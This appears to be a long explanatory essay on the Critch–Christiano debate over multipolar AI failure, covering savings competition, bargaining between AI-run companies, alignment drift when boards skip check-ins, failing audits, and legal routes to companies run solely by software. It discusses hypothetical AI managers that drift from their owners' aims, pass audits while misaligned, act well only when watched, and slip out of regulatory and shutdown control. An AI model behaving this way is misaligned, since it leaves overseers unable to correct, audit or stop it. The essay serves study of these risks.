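In Christiano's example, one person saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%. He wrote that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half.

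He gave no formula, but a simple one produces a similar result. If everyone earns the same return and reinvests their savings, each person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to their savings rate, *s*. While the economy grows by a factor *G*, a small owner's share of it changes by a factor of

*G*^(*s*/0.99 − 1)

For *G* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.95, this is 0.69, so the owner loses about a third rather than half. Other savings rates give very different results:

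| Owner's savings rate | Final share, as a multiple of the original share | Final wealth, as a multiple of the original wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 6,900 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 4,300 |
| 75% | 0.11 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 105 |
| 25% | 0.001 | 10 |

Someone who spends 5% of their income stays influential, but someone who spends half loses almost all their influence. Christiano put the world's current savings rate at about 25%, so people would have to save much more than they do now to stay influential. They could probably afford to, because even the owner who saves only half their income ends up 105 times richer.

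The percentages also exaggerate the cost, since people's basic needs don't grow with the economy. Suppose an owner puts 5% of their wealth into a fund for people and reinvests everything the other 95% earns. Even against rivals who reinvest everything, the owner's share, not counting the fund, falls by 5% once and then stays the same. Christiano similarly wrote that a society could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life using only a small fraction of its initial wealth.

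"Slowly" here is measured by how much the economy grows, not by years. A 10,000-fold expansion is about 13 doublings, which would take roughly 310 years at 3% annual growth but only about 13 years if output doubled every year.

The formula also depends on assumptions about returns, taxes and property. The most important is that all owners earn the same return, because a higher return helps a rival as much as a higher savings rate does. If two owners save the same proportion of their income but one earns twice the return, the other's share falls to 1% of its original size, just as it would if that owner had spent half their income. So the low cost of supporting people would not protect them if companies that ignored people were much more profitable for some other reason.

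The formula leaves out taxes. Christiano said taxes typically transfer far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this competition would transfer the other way. Countries might cut taxes to attract companies, but he expected this effect to be even slower.

Finally, the formula treats property as secure. Christiano thought people had historically lost wealth to war much faster than they would lose it by saving too little. If competition over savings caused harm, he expected the harm to come from a space race, insecure property rights or a war between high-saving and low-saving blocs. He therefore wanted more discussion of treaties that could prevent such conflicts.

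### What human values cost in the long run

Christiano also relied on an argument from a blog post by Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future. Shulman imagined two neighboring civilizations that start to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts would seem to have the advantage because they spend nothing on happiness.

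Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed first and create happy lives afterwards. Their space probes would need only some extra instructions to switch to this second task, which might take up a billionth of a probe's data storage and slow it by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year while the Locusts traveled 10 billion light-years.

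This race has an end, because the universe is expanding and probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years. A tiny handicap therefore need not be decisive, though it would be in an endless race. The probes' instructions would also survive the journey, since computers can compare copies of their data and correct errors, whereas living things mutate. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the plan would work but would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman thought programming a probe to be patient would be easier than finding a patient human.

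The argument depends on being able to postpone the spending. The Eudaimonians can wait billions of years to create happy people, but people already alive need food, water and air throughout the race, so the fund is a better comparison for them than the probes. Shulman also assumes that the probes' goals stay fixed, whereas Critch worries that societies will change their goals while they compete.

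### Critch's two cultures

Critch agreed that "the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny". He disagreed about the early period, when several powers are still competing to develop and use AI. His example involves two cultures, A and B:

1. Both cultures have AI that can transform the economy, and both want to preserve human values.
2. A subculture inside A, called A′, starts to put efficient business ahead of those values. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and agree on rules against it.
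3. A′ comes to dominate public debate in A and makes A more productive than B, for instance by building fully automated companies.
4. A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to stop A′, so B lets a similar subculture develop.
5. These small advantages add up. Power passes to people who don't care whether humanity survives, until they lose control as well.

In this example, the AI systems do what A′ wants, so the danger comes from people's changing priorities. Whether such systems would count as aligned is a separate dispute.

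Christiano questioned the third step, asking why A′ would outcompete B. Critch had ruled out A′ winning by using AI systems it can't control. A′ could also gain an advantage by investing almost all its wealth while B spends some on people, but Christiano thought this was too small for A′ to dominate.

Critch answered that people in B who want more influence will often find it easiest to invest in businesses like those of A′, or to copy them. Christiano agreed that A′ would then have an advantage, but asked why A′ had been better at gaining influence in the first place. Copying can explain how an advantage spreads but not where it comes from, so Critch's third step remains unsupported.

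Two later works suggest where the advantage might come from. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), companies that insist on strict human oversight would probably lose business to companies that give AI more control. Companies that employ people also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, so investors would prefer companies that can expand without hiring. But B could also replace its workers and support them out of its profits. These costs would put B at a disadvantage only if it insisted on keeping people in their jobs or in control.

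Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the cost of control more directly. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result falls much less because checking takes human time and experience. AI agents can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check. A company gains by using the unchecked work, while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues warn this could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while people lose control over what the economy produces.

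This would give A′ a plausible and possibly large advantage over B, because A′ could skip the checks, which may cost far more than feeding people. However, the argument is theoretical, and it partly supports Christiano, who wrote that if the main cost is making sure that AI systems do what their owners want, the easiest way to reduce it is to work on single/single alignment.

### Whether shared values give an advantage

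While trying to understand Critch's position, Christiano suggested another possible source of advantage, citing Wei Dai's argument about groups whose members all want the same thing. Critch called the argument "pretty important" and said it was a theme of the production web story.

Dai (2019) explains in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies tend to stop growing at a certain size, despite the many advantages of being large, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have their own interests, so they withhold information, and the company has to monitor them. If all the workers were artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human-level abilities, and had the same goals as the chief executive, these costs would almost disappear and the company could grow much larger. Dai thought that some countries might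 even put all their productive resources under one AGI to outcompete the rest.

Critch took this to mean that if people and their institutions bargain badly, simple goals such as gaining power could gradually displace values that are hard to express. Christiano replied that this was "a totally different claim". Dai's argument applies to any shared goal, so a company whose AI workers all served one generous owner would save just as much on coordination as one that cared only about production.

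Christiano also doubted that the production web would benefit from shared values, because it consists of rival companies. He asked Critch to imagine productive widget industries in both the United States and China. To overwhelm both countries, the two industries would have to cooperate better with each other than the two governments do. But an American company would do better by selling its knowledge to Chinese rivals than by giving it away, and selling it would also be better for the United States. Each company would want to make more widgets itself and would gain nothing by helping a rival make more.

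Christiano added that monopolies in the web would charge each other whatever price earned them the most profit. Critch replied that two monopolies could still agree on lower prices if both benefited, since automated companies negotiate faster and more inventively.

Standard economics supports Critch on this point. In an invented example, a steelmaker sells to a machine maker, each machine takes one unit of steel, and there are no other costs. Customers buy 12 − *P* machines at a price of *P*. If each company sets its own price to maximize its profit, steel costs 6, machines cost 9, and customers buy 3 machines, so the companies earn 27 in total. If they agree to sell machines at 6, customers buy 6 machines and the companies earn 36, which they can divide so that both are better off.

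Companies can make this deal without sharing any values, and those that support people could gain just as much from it as those that are indifferent to them. Critch's argument therefore also requires that companies will reach agreements about production but fail to reach them about protecting people. He stated this in his replies to Christiano but did not show it. One reason to believe it is that companies can easily measure a delivery of steel, while nobody knows how to measure whether a thousand companies have respected human values. This reason is weaker for some of the things people need most, such as clean water and breathable air, which are easy to measure.

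### Economic models of machines that reinvest

Economists have studied similar questions with formal models. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats people and machines in the same way. Both supply labor, and both use up part of what the economy produces in order to maintain and improve themselves or to multiply. The two amounts together equal total output:

*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*)

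*X*ₕ is what people use and *X*ₘ is what machines use. *L* is the labor each group supplies, *A* is its productivity, and *T* is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Machines can gain control of more resources by being more productive, which corresponds to higher returns in Christiano's example, or by being more patient, which corresponds to higher savings. Korinek concludes that an economy run by machines for machines is possible.

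The current economy is far from this. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, used the US national accounts for 2018, counting consumption as spending on people and investment as spending on machines. Consumption made up 68% of output and investment 18%. He thought this considerably understated the machines' share, because companies record most of their spending on AI as running costs.

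Sachs and Kotlikoff showed in 2012 that automation can hold back investment by reducing workers' wages, which leaves them less to save. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that automation can also increase savings from sources other than wages, so investment could continue even if most people had nothing left to save. Christiano's example is about people who already own part of the economy, so it provides little reassurance about those who live on wages.

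In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) study how to share the income from such an economy. If AI can do all essential work and stays aligned with people, they expect almost all income to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. They cite estimates of American inequality, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything): 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. So they recommend giving everyone a share of the capital, or taxing capital to pay everyone an income.

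In Growiec and colleagues' model, income that goes to autonomous AI is lost to a country's people, just as income that goes to foreign owners is. But they assume that without new policies, inequality in the ownership of each kind of asset stays constant. The model therefore can't show whether owners who ignore people would gradually displace those who support them, the question Critch and Christiano disagree about.

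Korinek thinks the danger to humanity comes from the scarcity of things like land and energy. In the savings example, the owner who saves half ends up 105 times richer but with only a hundredth of their original share. The smaller share doesn't matter for goods that factories can make more of, but the supply of land is fixed, so richer bidders could push its price beyond what this owner can pay. Christiano considered whether a livable environment could become very expensive relative to the size of the economy, and found no plausible version of that scenario.

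People who owned land would benefit from its rising price, while those who paid rent or bought their food could go hungry even though the economy had a huge surplus. Korinek's proposals include reserving property rights for humans and giving people a regular income that covers basic needs.

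## Whether aligned AI managers would prevent the disaster

Keeping people alive may cost little, as Christiano argued, but that helps them only if the AI managers who control the money spend it for that purpose. The managers in the production web stories don't, and Christiano and Kosoy blamed this on ordinary single/single misalignment, in which each system fails its own owners.

Kosoy accepted that a world with many AI systems could raise technical problems of its own. Systems that faithfully serve different people might still harm each other's users, as fishing crews do when they empty a shared lake. Aligned systems might have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, so they would need to be safe without being less capable. A single system might have to serve several people who disagree. But she didn't think the stories highlighted any of these problems.

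Critch replied that he had meant the problem of faithful systems that harm each other's users. He also asked whether Kosoy had inferred that the systems were misaligned from the bad ending or from a particular decision. He offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made any decision she named. Christiano admitted that the stories describe few concrete decisions, but he had several in mind that an AI manager would have to make.

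### What an aligned manager would do

Christiano's questions were about how an AI chief executive could serve its shareholders and still take part in the disaster:

- Why would the company pursue production at all, rather than whatever its shareholders want?
- How would it lose control of its resources, so that it could no longer pay them out to shareholders?
- Why wouldn't the chief executive sit down with the board and discuss the situation openly?
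- If food and oxygen were desperately short, why wouldn't it work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories and supply electricity?

The board in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is "concerned and overwhelmed", so its members would presumably welcome an explanation. Christiano thought the AI manager would also want to give one, because human cooperation might help avert an outcome that would also be bad for its company. He acknowledged that the process might be invisible even to the AI systems involved, but he found it hard to see why it would be.

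Christiano could think of two ways in which a company might stop benefiting people. An aligned chief executive might hand over to a misaligned one, in which case Kosoy was right. Or the chief executive might still want to help people but fear that the company would fall behind. In the second case, Christiano asked what exactly the company would have to give up to keep up, since it could gather resources as fast as its rivals and still let its shareholders decide how to use them.

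Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. Managers usually try to raise the value of the shares, which is not the same as helping the people who hold them. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, exploiting customers who also own its shares, or destroying a rival in which its shareholders have also invested. So an AI manager could faithfully follow the usual instructions of a modern company and still harm the company's owners.

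This could plausibly start the trouble, but it doesn't explain how the story ends. Shareholders who were running out of air would no longer care about the share price, and a manager that tried to do what they wanted would change its plans when they told it to.

### Why boards would stop checking

Critch answered by describing how an AI manager's decisions might come to match its board's wishes less well. At first they hold regular alignment check-ins, where the board reviews the manager's decisions and corrects it. The check-ins keep the manager closer to what the board wants, but they also slow the company down, and the board eventually notices that the company is falling behind competitors. It tells the manager to act without check-ins more and more often. The manager may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board replies that "done is better than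 perfect" and tells it to go ahead.

Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their AI managers reach an agreement to stop. Critch said one reason is antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on. He called the result a bargaining failure, meaning that all parties would prefer a different outcome but fail to agree on it. He had thought this was the obvious reading of his stories, and he regretted not using the term in them.

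In this account, the AI manager is highly aligned in that it does what the board says. It makes more trade-offs that the board dislikes, but it does so because the board asked for speed. Critch said it would keep the board "locally happy" with its decisions, given the fierce competition. He did not claim that it was perfectly aligned, or that a well-aligned manager would automatically be good at bargaining with other companies.

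The account explains well why telling the board wouldn't prevent the disaster. The manager does tell the board about the danger, but the board can't slow down rival companies. If its company alone brings back the check-ins, it loses business and the wider danger hardly changes.

The question about food is harder for Critch to answer, because a company can buy farmland for its own shareholders without an agreement with its rivals, and a manager would know that its board members want food even if it hadn't met them for a year. Critch replied that by this point in the story, the machines' alignment with human values has gradually declined because the companies could agree on production but not on protecting people. Each board accepted every small decline in its own company while wishing that the other companies would stop theirs.

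Critch and Christiano agree that the machines are badly misaligned by the end. They disagree about whether the machines started out well aligned, and whether competition between boards is enough to explain the change.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that part of the disagreement came from the word "aligned". Christiano seemed to treat it as a yes-or-no property, whereas Critch used it for a degree, or for the process of raising that degree. He expected alignment research to produce systems that are more aligned than before, but never a guarantee of perfection. He considered it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, because

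1^1,000,000 = 1, but 0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

The second number is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, which is practically zero. Critch didn't specify what the million things are, and the calculation fits some possibilities much better than others.

If humanity faced a million independent risks, each with a 0.01% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, it would almost certainly not survive them all. But most business decisions don't carry that kind of risk. If a million companies each had a 0.01% chance of going wrong, about a hundred would, and the other 999,900 might be able to contain the damage. The risks may not be independent either. If all the companies ran copies of one AI system, they might all fail together or not at all. The chance of failure could then stay near 0.01%, but a failure would leave no healthy companies to help.

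Multiplication fits Critch's own account better if it describes drift. Suppose that an AI manager keeps 99.99% of its alignment with each decision, that the errors all push in the same direction, and that nobody corrects them:

| Decisions since the last check-in | Remaining alignment |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

If each check-in restored the manager to full alignment, its alignment would never fall below 0.90 with a board that met it every thousand decisions. If the board waited for a hundred thousand decisions, alignment would fall almost to zero. On these assumptions, a manager that lost very little alignment with each decision could still become dangerous once the board stopped checking.

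The weak assumption is that nobody corrects the errors, because the manager might correct them itself. A system that really wants to serve its board has a reason to notice its own drift and ask for help. Critch considered this possibility, which he called a "basin of convergence" around perfect alignment, meaning that any system that starts close enough gets closer by itself. He doubted that the basin was wide, and that anyone could define it without considering the system's social surroundings, such as how other parties were prepared to bargain.

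Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, and thought even a single scale was too simple, but he said the systems in the stories would score badly on any scale. They know they could do something much better for their owners, but they don't care. He called a system that keeps him happy from day to day while drifting further from what he really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He expected existing machine learning methods to produce such systems if researchers made no progress on alignment.

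He gave two simpler cases of misalignment. In one, an assistant takes someone's property and won't return it on request, and the owner can prevent this only by checking every day. In the other, an assistant behaves well only when someone can check, while it understands that its actions will lead to its owner's death.

Since Christiano's definition concerns only motives, whether an AI manager is aligned depends on what it knows. A manager is still aligned if it obeys the order to hurry and makes more mistakes, but not if it foresees the death of its board and carries on. The stories don't specify which kind of manager they contain, but software that can run most of the world's industry would probably detect that the oxygen was running out, which favors Christiano's description of the later stages. Critch's description fits the early stages, in which the board chooses speed and the manager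 obeys, at least as well as Christiano's.

Christiano and Critch were closer on what companies would accept. Christiano expected many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that kept the board content and passed the best available audits, so he doubted that commercial incentives would make AI safe enough. Critch described the production web as misaligned with human culture as a whole, although each part serves the people around it well enough that they let it continue. He added that their standard for this is too low, and that better alignment technology would help.

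### What a check-in costs

One commenter suggested that the dispute depended on how hard the check-ins are. If a team of people can successfully do one in a couple of days, the system must have been only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought. If a check-in takes a large share of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description seems right. The commenter's guess, which they called unsubstantiated, was that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive company.

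Check-ins that take two days a year use about half a percent of a company's time, so boards would have little reason to give them up. This is a difficulty for Critch's argument. The delay would matter more if the company had to stop work while it waited, since two days is a long time for a firm whose software closes deals in minutes. But the AI manager could usually keep working during the review and hold back only the decisions that depended on it.

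Board meetings can also continue but become worthless. Overloaded members could start approving decisions without comment, like the code reviewers that He and colleagues studied, especially if the manager's reports grew longer and harder to follow. The check-in would then still take few hours but correct very little.

The same commenter drew a broader contrast between Critch and Christiano, concerning AI systems that honestly pursue profit or approval, which is close to what people want but not the same. Such systems would not be plotting against anyone, so strong institutions, careful monitoring and weaker competition might keep them in check indefinitely. The commenter called this approach "AI Safety via Constant Vigilance" and thought that Critch considered it possible at least sometimes, while Christiano considered it nearly always easier to fix the misalignment itself.

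A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it some months earlier while working out what to expect if alignment turned out to be hard. "Outer" misalignment means the goal people train a system to pursue differs from what they want. The commenter read the story as a counterexample to relying on constant vigilance, because people in it try to keep watch and succeed for a while before the approach fails catastrophically.

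### Whether AI systems could do the bargaining

If the boards' real problem is that they can't reach an agreement, they could ask their AI managers to work one out. Kosoy developed this objection after restating what she took to be Critch's argument:

1. Making an AI system more aligned always costs some capability.
2. AI systems that are not designed to cooperate therefore have to sacrifice alignment or go out of business.
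3. AI systems that are designed to cooperate can make deals that let them all stay aligned.
4. Such deals pay, so companies will want cooperative systems once researchers know how to build them.

Kosoy thought the argument had merit. But she replied that if people had solved single/single alignment, they could ask an aligned AI system to design a cooperative one, even if the first system was poor at cooperation. She also thought AI systems would have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She found it plausible that solving single/single alignment would be enough to solve cooperation too, though she wanted more research on the question.

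Another commenter asked why several of the AI chief executives in Critch's account didn't independently warn their boards where the race was heading, propose a plan for slowing down, and take it to the other companies. Shulman also expected aligned AI systems to do much of the technical work on cooperation once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI.

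A further commenter offered an example that can be used to test these claims. Two advanced AI systems each have goals that are 90% human values and 10% control of resources:

*U* = 0.9 × (human values) + 0.1 × (control of resources)

Their training has taught them to play Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The commenter supposed that the only equilibrium was ruthless competition that made the Earth uninhabitable. Both systems would then be "pretty much aligned" but would together kill everyone.

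Whether this can happen depends on how many systems there are. As a simple illustration, suppose both parts of the goal are scored from 0 to 1 and there are *n* systems. Each one that competes ruthlessly raises its own control of resources from 0 to 1 and does 1/*n* of the damage that would make the Earth uninhabitable. With two systems, the resources gained by competing raise a system's overall score by 0.1, but the damage lowers it by 0.45, so both hold back. With ten, competing still adds 0.1 but subtracts only 0.09, so all ten compete. Each ends up with a score of 0.1, whereas it would have had 0.9 if all ten had held back.

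In general, competing pays once *n* is larger than the weight on human values divided by the weight on control:

| Weight on human values | Weight on control | Number of systems at which competing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 10,000 |

This model supports Critch's warning about numbers close to 1 better than his own arithmetic does. In it, a few systems that are 99.99% aligned are harmless, but an economy with 10,000 of them destroys itself without any drift or mistakes. The model also weakens Christiano's claim that the systems could do something much better for their owners, because a single system that holds back among 10,000 competitors prevents only a ten-thousandth of the damage.

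The model covers only things everyone shares, such as the atmosphere, so it doesn't explain why a company would fail to store food for its own shareholders. Better alignment also helps a lot in the model, because each tenfold cut in the weight on control lets about ten times as many systems coexist safely. If the weight were zero, the systems would never compete.

With the same numbers, delegation is attractive because ten systems that expect a score of 0.1 could get 0.9 by making a deal. Each could promise to hold back if, and only if, it could see that all the others would too. This promise would leave no system worse off, because if any refused, they would all compete and get 0.1 as before. This is similar to Kosoy's point that a small chance of cooperation is enough.

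The promise works only if each system can tell whether the others will keep it. Critch has listed among his research interests "open source game theory", which studies players who can read each other's code and could therefore check such promises. With ten systems, one that deceived the other nine would score 0.91 instead of 0.9, so a small penalty would remove the incentive to cheat. With a thousand systems, the gain from cheating is ten times as large, and each system has 999 others to check.

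The commenter who proposed the example had doubts about it too. AI systems might plan by predicting what a thoughtful person would approve of, and no such person would approve of ruining the Earth to win a contest. Such systems should also get better at bargaining as they get better at everything else. Systems that bargained badly might also be bad at gaining resources. They might attack each other early on and both end up crippled, or one might win, which would be tolerable if its goals were mostly human ones. The commenter concluded that the stories depend on AI systems that can bargain over only some of their goals, perhaps the ones easiest to measure, and suggested that Critch describe what kind of training would produce them.

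Boards would also have to permit the delegation. Those that feared antitrust law or hoped to win the race might forbid their managers to discuss slowing down, and an obedient manager would comply. Kosoy's argument is therefore strongest if the AI managers can persuade their boards before the race has gone far. Aligned managers would at least try to persuade them, unlike the managers in the original stories.

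### Two failures in one story

Critch's post quotes a passage by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In it, a man called Bob uses AI to build a great business, and in return the AI gets the future. Bob and the AI gain, while the rest of the world loses. Critch introduced the passage as a case of short-sighted people using aligned AI, but Grace wrote that the outcome required both that Bob misuse the AI and that the AI be misaligned.

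Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, came to a similar view in April 2021 when he compared Critch's stories with Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He found them quite similar and thought both described a plausible way for things to go wrong. Critch presented the disaster more as a failure of coordination, while Christiano's title presented it as a failure of alignment. Shah's best guess was that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment. But he thought each failure made the other much more dangerous, and that eliminating either one, or even making it much less severe, would make the story no longer seem very plausible.

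## Why people fail to stop the AI-run companies

Governments can still send auditors, judges or soldiers if AI managers turn against people's interests. None of them stops the companies in the production web stories, even in story 1c, where they try hardest.

In story 1a of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, auditors can no longer trace payments once the companies stop using human-run banks. In story 1c, automated banks keep the companies as customers, and governments require reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society, but competition between countries loosens these rules. When citizens later ask officials to shut the companies down, officials find no way to do it without a civil war.

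Critch concludes that banks and governments eventually fall behind, and that how or when this happens doesn't matter. As with the order of automation, he assumes that they fall behind instead of deriving it. The banks in 1c automate to keep up, but regulators in the story never get the chance to do the same.

### Audits that find nothing

Story 1c suggests that audits could fail even with good records. A company could report every one of the millions of deals it makes each day, and an official might still not understand why it made them. Since nobody can read the company's real objectives from its software, its account of how it benefits society would be only as reliable as the system that wrote it.

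Regulators could use AI to check transactions as fast as the companies make them, but they would then have to trust the AI. Critch endorses a 2019 proposal by Clark and Hadfield to use market-like competition to develop ways of regulating AI that keep pace with the technology.

Critch and Russell use food regulation as a more familiar precedent. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health, although nobody could notice the lead in a single meal. The US Food and Drug Administration protects the public by testing products, and shops and pharmacies have to keep legible records. The precedent is encouraging because these rules address gradual harm that customers can't detect. But food companies comply partly because they have to sell to people, so governments would need to impose similar rules on automated companies before those companies could survive by trading with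 each other.

Auditors also need to know who controls a company. LoPucki wrote in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that most American states sold companies whose owners could stay anonymous, so officials couldn't tell which companies had a human in control. A program could hide behind several layers of such companies and trade with people who didn't know they were dealing with a program.

### Cheap goods and the consumer welfare standard

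The companies sell people many goods at very low prices. Critch writes that this makes liability or harm difficult or impossible to prove in court, because the legal system relies on the consumer welfare standard in antitrust policy, which deals with monopolies, mergers and agreements between competitors. Under this standard, which American courts adopted in the late 1970s, judges ask whether a company's conduct harms consumers, mainly through higher prices, lower output or poorer quality. Companies that halved the price of housing and electricity would be unlikely to fail this test.

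That is a gap in antitrust law, but people can sue a company on other grounds. A farmer whose well runs dry can claim for property damage, and an environmental agency can enforce pollution limits, without having to show that prices rose.

These laws have weaknesses too. If a thousand companies each take a little groundwater, the farmer may be unable to prove which of them emptied the well. Early in the story, there is also no damage to sue over, because people are losing only the ability to manage without the companies, and courts don't normally treat that as an injury. Legislators could change the law, but voters who enjoy the cheap goods may not ask them to.

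Antitrust law might even do harm in the story, since Critch also thinks it discourages boards from agreeing to slow down together.

### Countries that compete for the companies

The loosening of rules in 1c resembles the way American states compete to sell corporate charters, the documents that create companies. A company can move its charter from one state to another quickly and easily. The law professor Roberta Romano praised this competition in 1993 for making states responsive to investors. But LoPucki argues that if companies want no regulation and can choose who regulates them, the competition leads to "no meaningful regulation at all".

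A production web would be harder to move than a company's charter. It consists of mines, power stations and factories, and a government can tax, inspect or seize any of these on its territory, wherever the owner is registered. Countries could still compete for new factories, as they do in 1c, but a country that already had many would have a lot of power over their owners.

Competition doesn't always lower standards, either. Critch cites Hunt (2020), who points out that countries and companies have also raced to the top and to the middle, and that the result may differ between industries.

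Regions as well as countries compete for AI companies. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) describes a "regulatory arms race" between the United States and China. American states lead on AI rules while the federal government stays in the background, and Chinese local governments play a large part in testing and carrying out policy. This gives companies more authorities to choose from. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for states to stop regulating AI on their own. A single national rule would end the competition between states, but a loose one would give companies the freedom they wanted without having to move.

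### What a shutdown would cost

Officials in story 1c would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. The number of these people, and how desperate they would be, depends on how quickly a country could replace what the companies supply.

A simple example shows why delay matters so much. Suppose the companies supply a share *d* of a country's food, and after a sudden shutdown people can rebuild their own production at a rate *r*, measured as a share of the country's needs per year. The shortage starts at *d* and disappears after *d*/*r* years. The total amount of missing food, in years of normal consumption, is

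*d*² / (2*r*)

With invented numbers and a rebuilding rate of 10 percentage points a year, this gives:

| Share of food from the companies | Years until recovery | Missing food, in years of normal consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 8 | 3.2 |

Each time dependence doubles, the shortage quadruples. A country with three months of food in storage could get through the first case, but the third would probably kill many of its people. But at 20% dependence the companies still seem very beneficial, so few people would support a shutdown when it would do the least harm.

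A government could avoid the shortage by rebuilding first and shutting the companies down afterwards. Governments already subsidize farms and arms makers to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. Rebuilding first would work only if the companies tolerated it and people were willing to spend years paying more for goods than the companies would charge. The stories don't explore this option.

The endings in Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling range from an organized shutdown followed by decades of hardship to war or extinction. In the example, the organized shutdown, which is the best of these endings, would be like a country that got 80% of its food from the companies and could rebuild only 4 percentage points a year, so recovery would take 20 years.

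Critch and Russell put the turning point much earlier, when the companies begin to do more harm than good. They say the people in the story have trouble perceiving this moment, and that the change becomes irreversible before anyone organizes against it.

### Oil, tobacco, colonies and ants

Critch and Russell use several comparisons to argue that people can lose control of something they have built. For example, people built the fossil fuel industry but now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation in many countries. An AI industry could behave similarly and might do so much faster.

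This comparison fits well because people depend on fuel for heat, transport and food, and the damage from burning it is gradual and widely shared. But oil companies need human customers, so their sales fall when people find something better. Britain, for example, closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, after other sources had replaced coal. A closed network of automated companies wouldn't lose its market this way.

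Tobacco is a better parallel for delay but a weaker one for dependence, because smokers can live without cigarettes and society can live without the industry. Tobacco companies resisted regulation for many years while their customers died, although governments had every legal power they needed. Many countries eventually imposed high taxes, advertising bans and smoking bans. The example supports Critch and Russell's claim that an industry can obstruct governments, but it doesn't show that an industry can do so forever. In the production web story, a delay of a few decades could be enough to keep people from stopping the companies in time.

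They also mention colonies that at first depended on a home country and later became strong enough to revolt. This example captures the companies' growing self-sufficiency better than the two industries do. But the colonists were people, who needed the same air and water as everyone at home, and independence rarely threatened the home country's survival.

The last comparison is with ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees to survive. People would still be able to digest bread, but they could lose the farms, tools and skills needed to make it. Replacing those would take years, and people would go hungry within weeks. The comparison also understates the danger, because the tree benefits from keeping alive the ants that guard it, while the automated companies would gain nothing from keeping people alive.

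### Whether a company can legally run without people

The companies in the stories still have boards, so the plot doesn't require companies without any people. But a company without people would be harder for officials to stop, because they would have no owner or director to summon, fine or arrest.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law already allows it. As Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, explains, the limited liability company (LLC) is so flexible that its founders can set up almost any form of control. His method has three steps:

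1. A person founds an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the legal term for an owner.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which a program's output determines what the company does, and under which the company continues if it has no members.
3. The person leaves.

The software can then use the company to own property, sign contracts and sue. More than twenty states have based their LLC laws on a model law that dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members, but the operating agreement can change or remove this rule. New York allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

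Lawyers tend to reply that a court would find some way to forbid this. Bayern answers such objections, including the suggestion that judges would fear a robot takeover, in a longer essay, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). He doubts that the question would often reach a judge. Someone who sells a house to such a company never sees its operating agreement, and it's unclear why she should get the house back and keep the money just because software bought it.

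He also thinks judges would struggle to separate companies with no members from companies with one. They already accept single-member companies, and a cooperative member who never interferes has much the same effect as no member. A ban on memberless companies in one state wouldn't achieve much either, because American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

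LoPucki largely accepts Bayern's reading of the law but is alarmed by it. He claims that programs can lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), which Bayern wrote with several colleagues, discusses variants of the method under English, German and Swiss law. A program that controls one company could found others and put more programs in charge of them. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime at first, since nobody can imprison a program.

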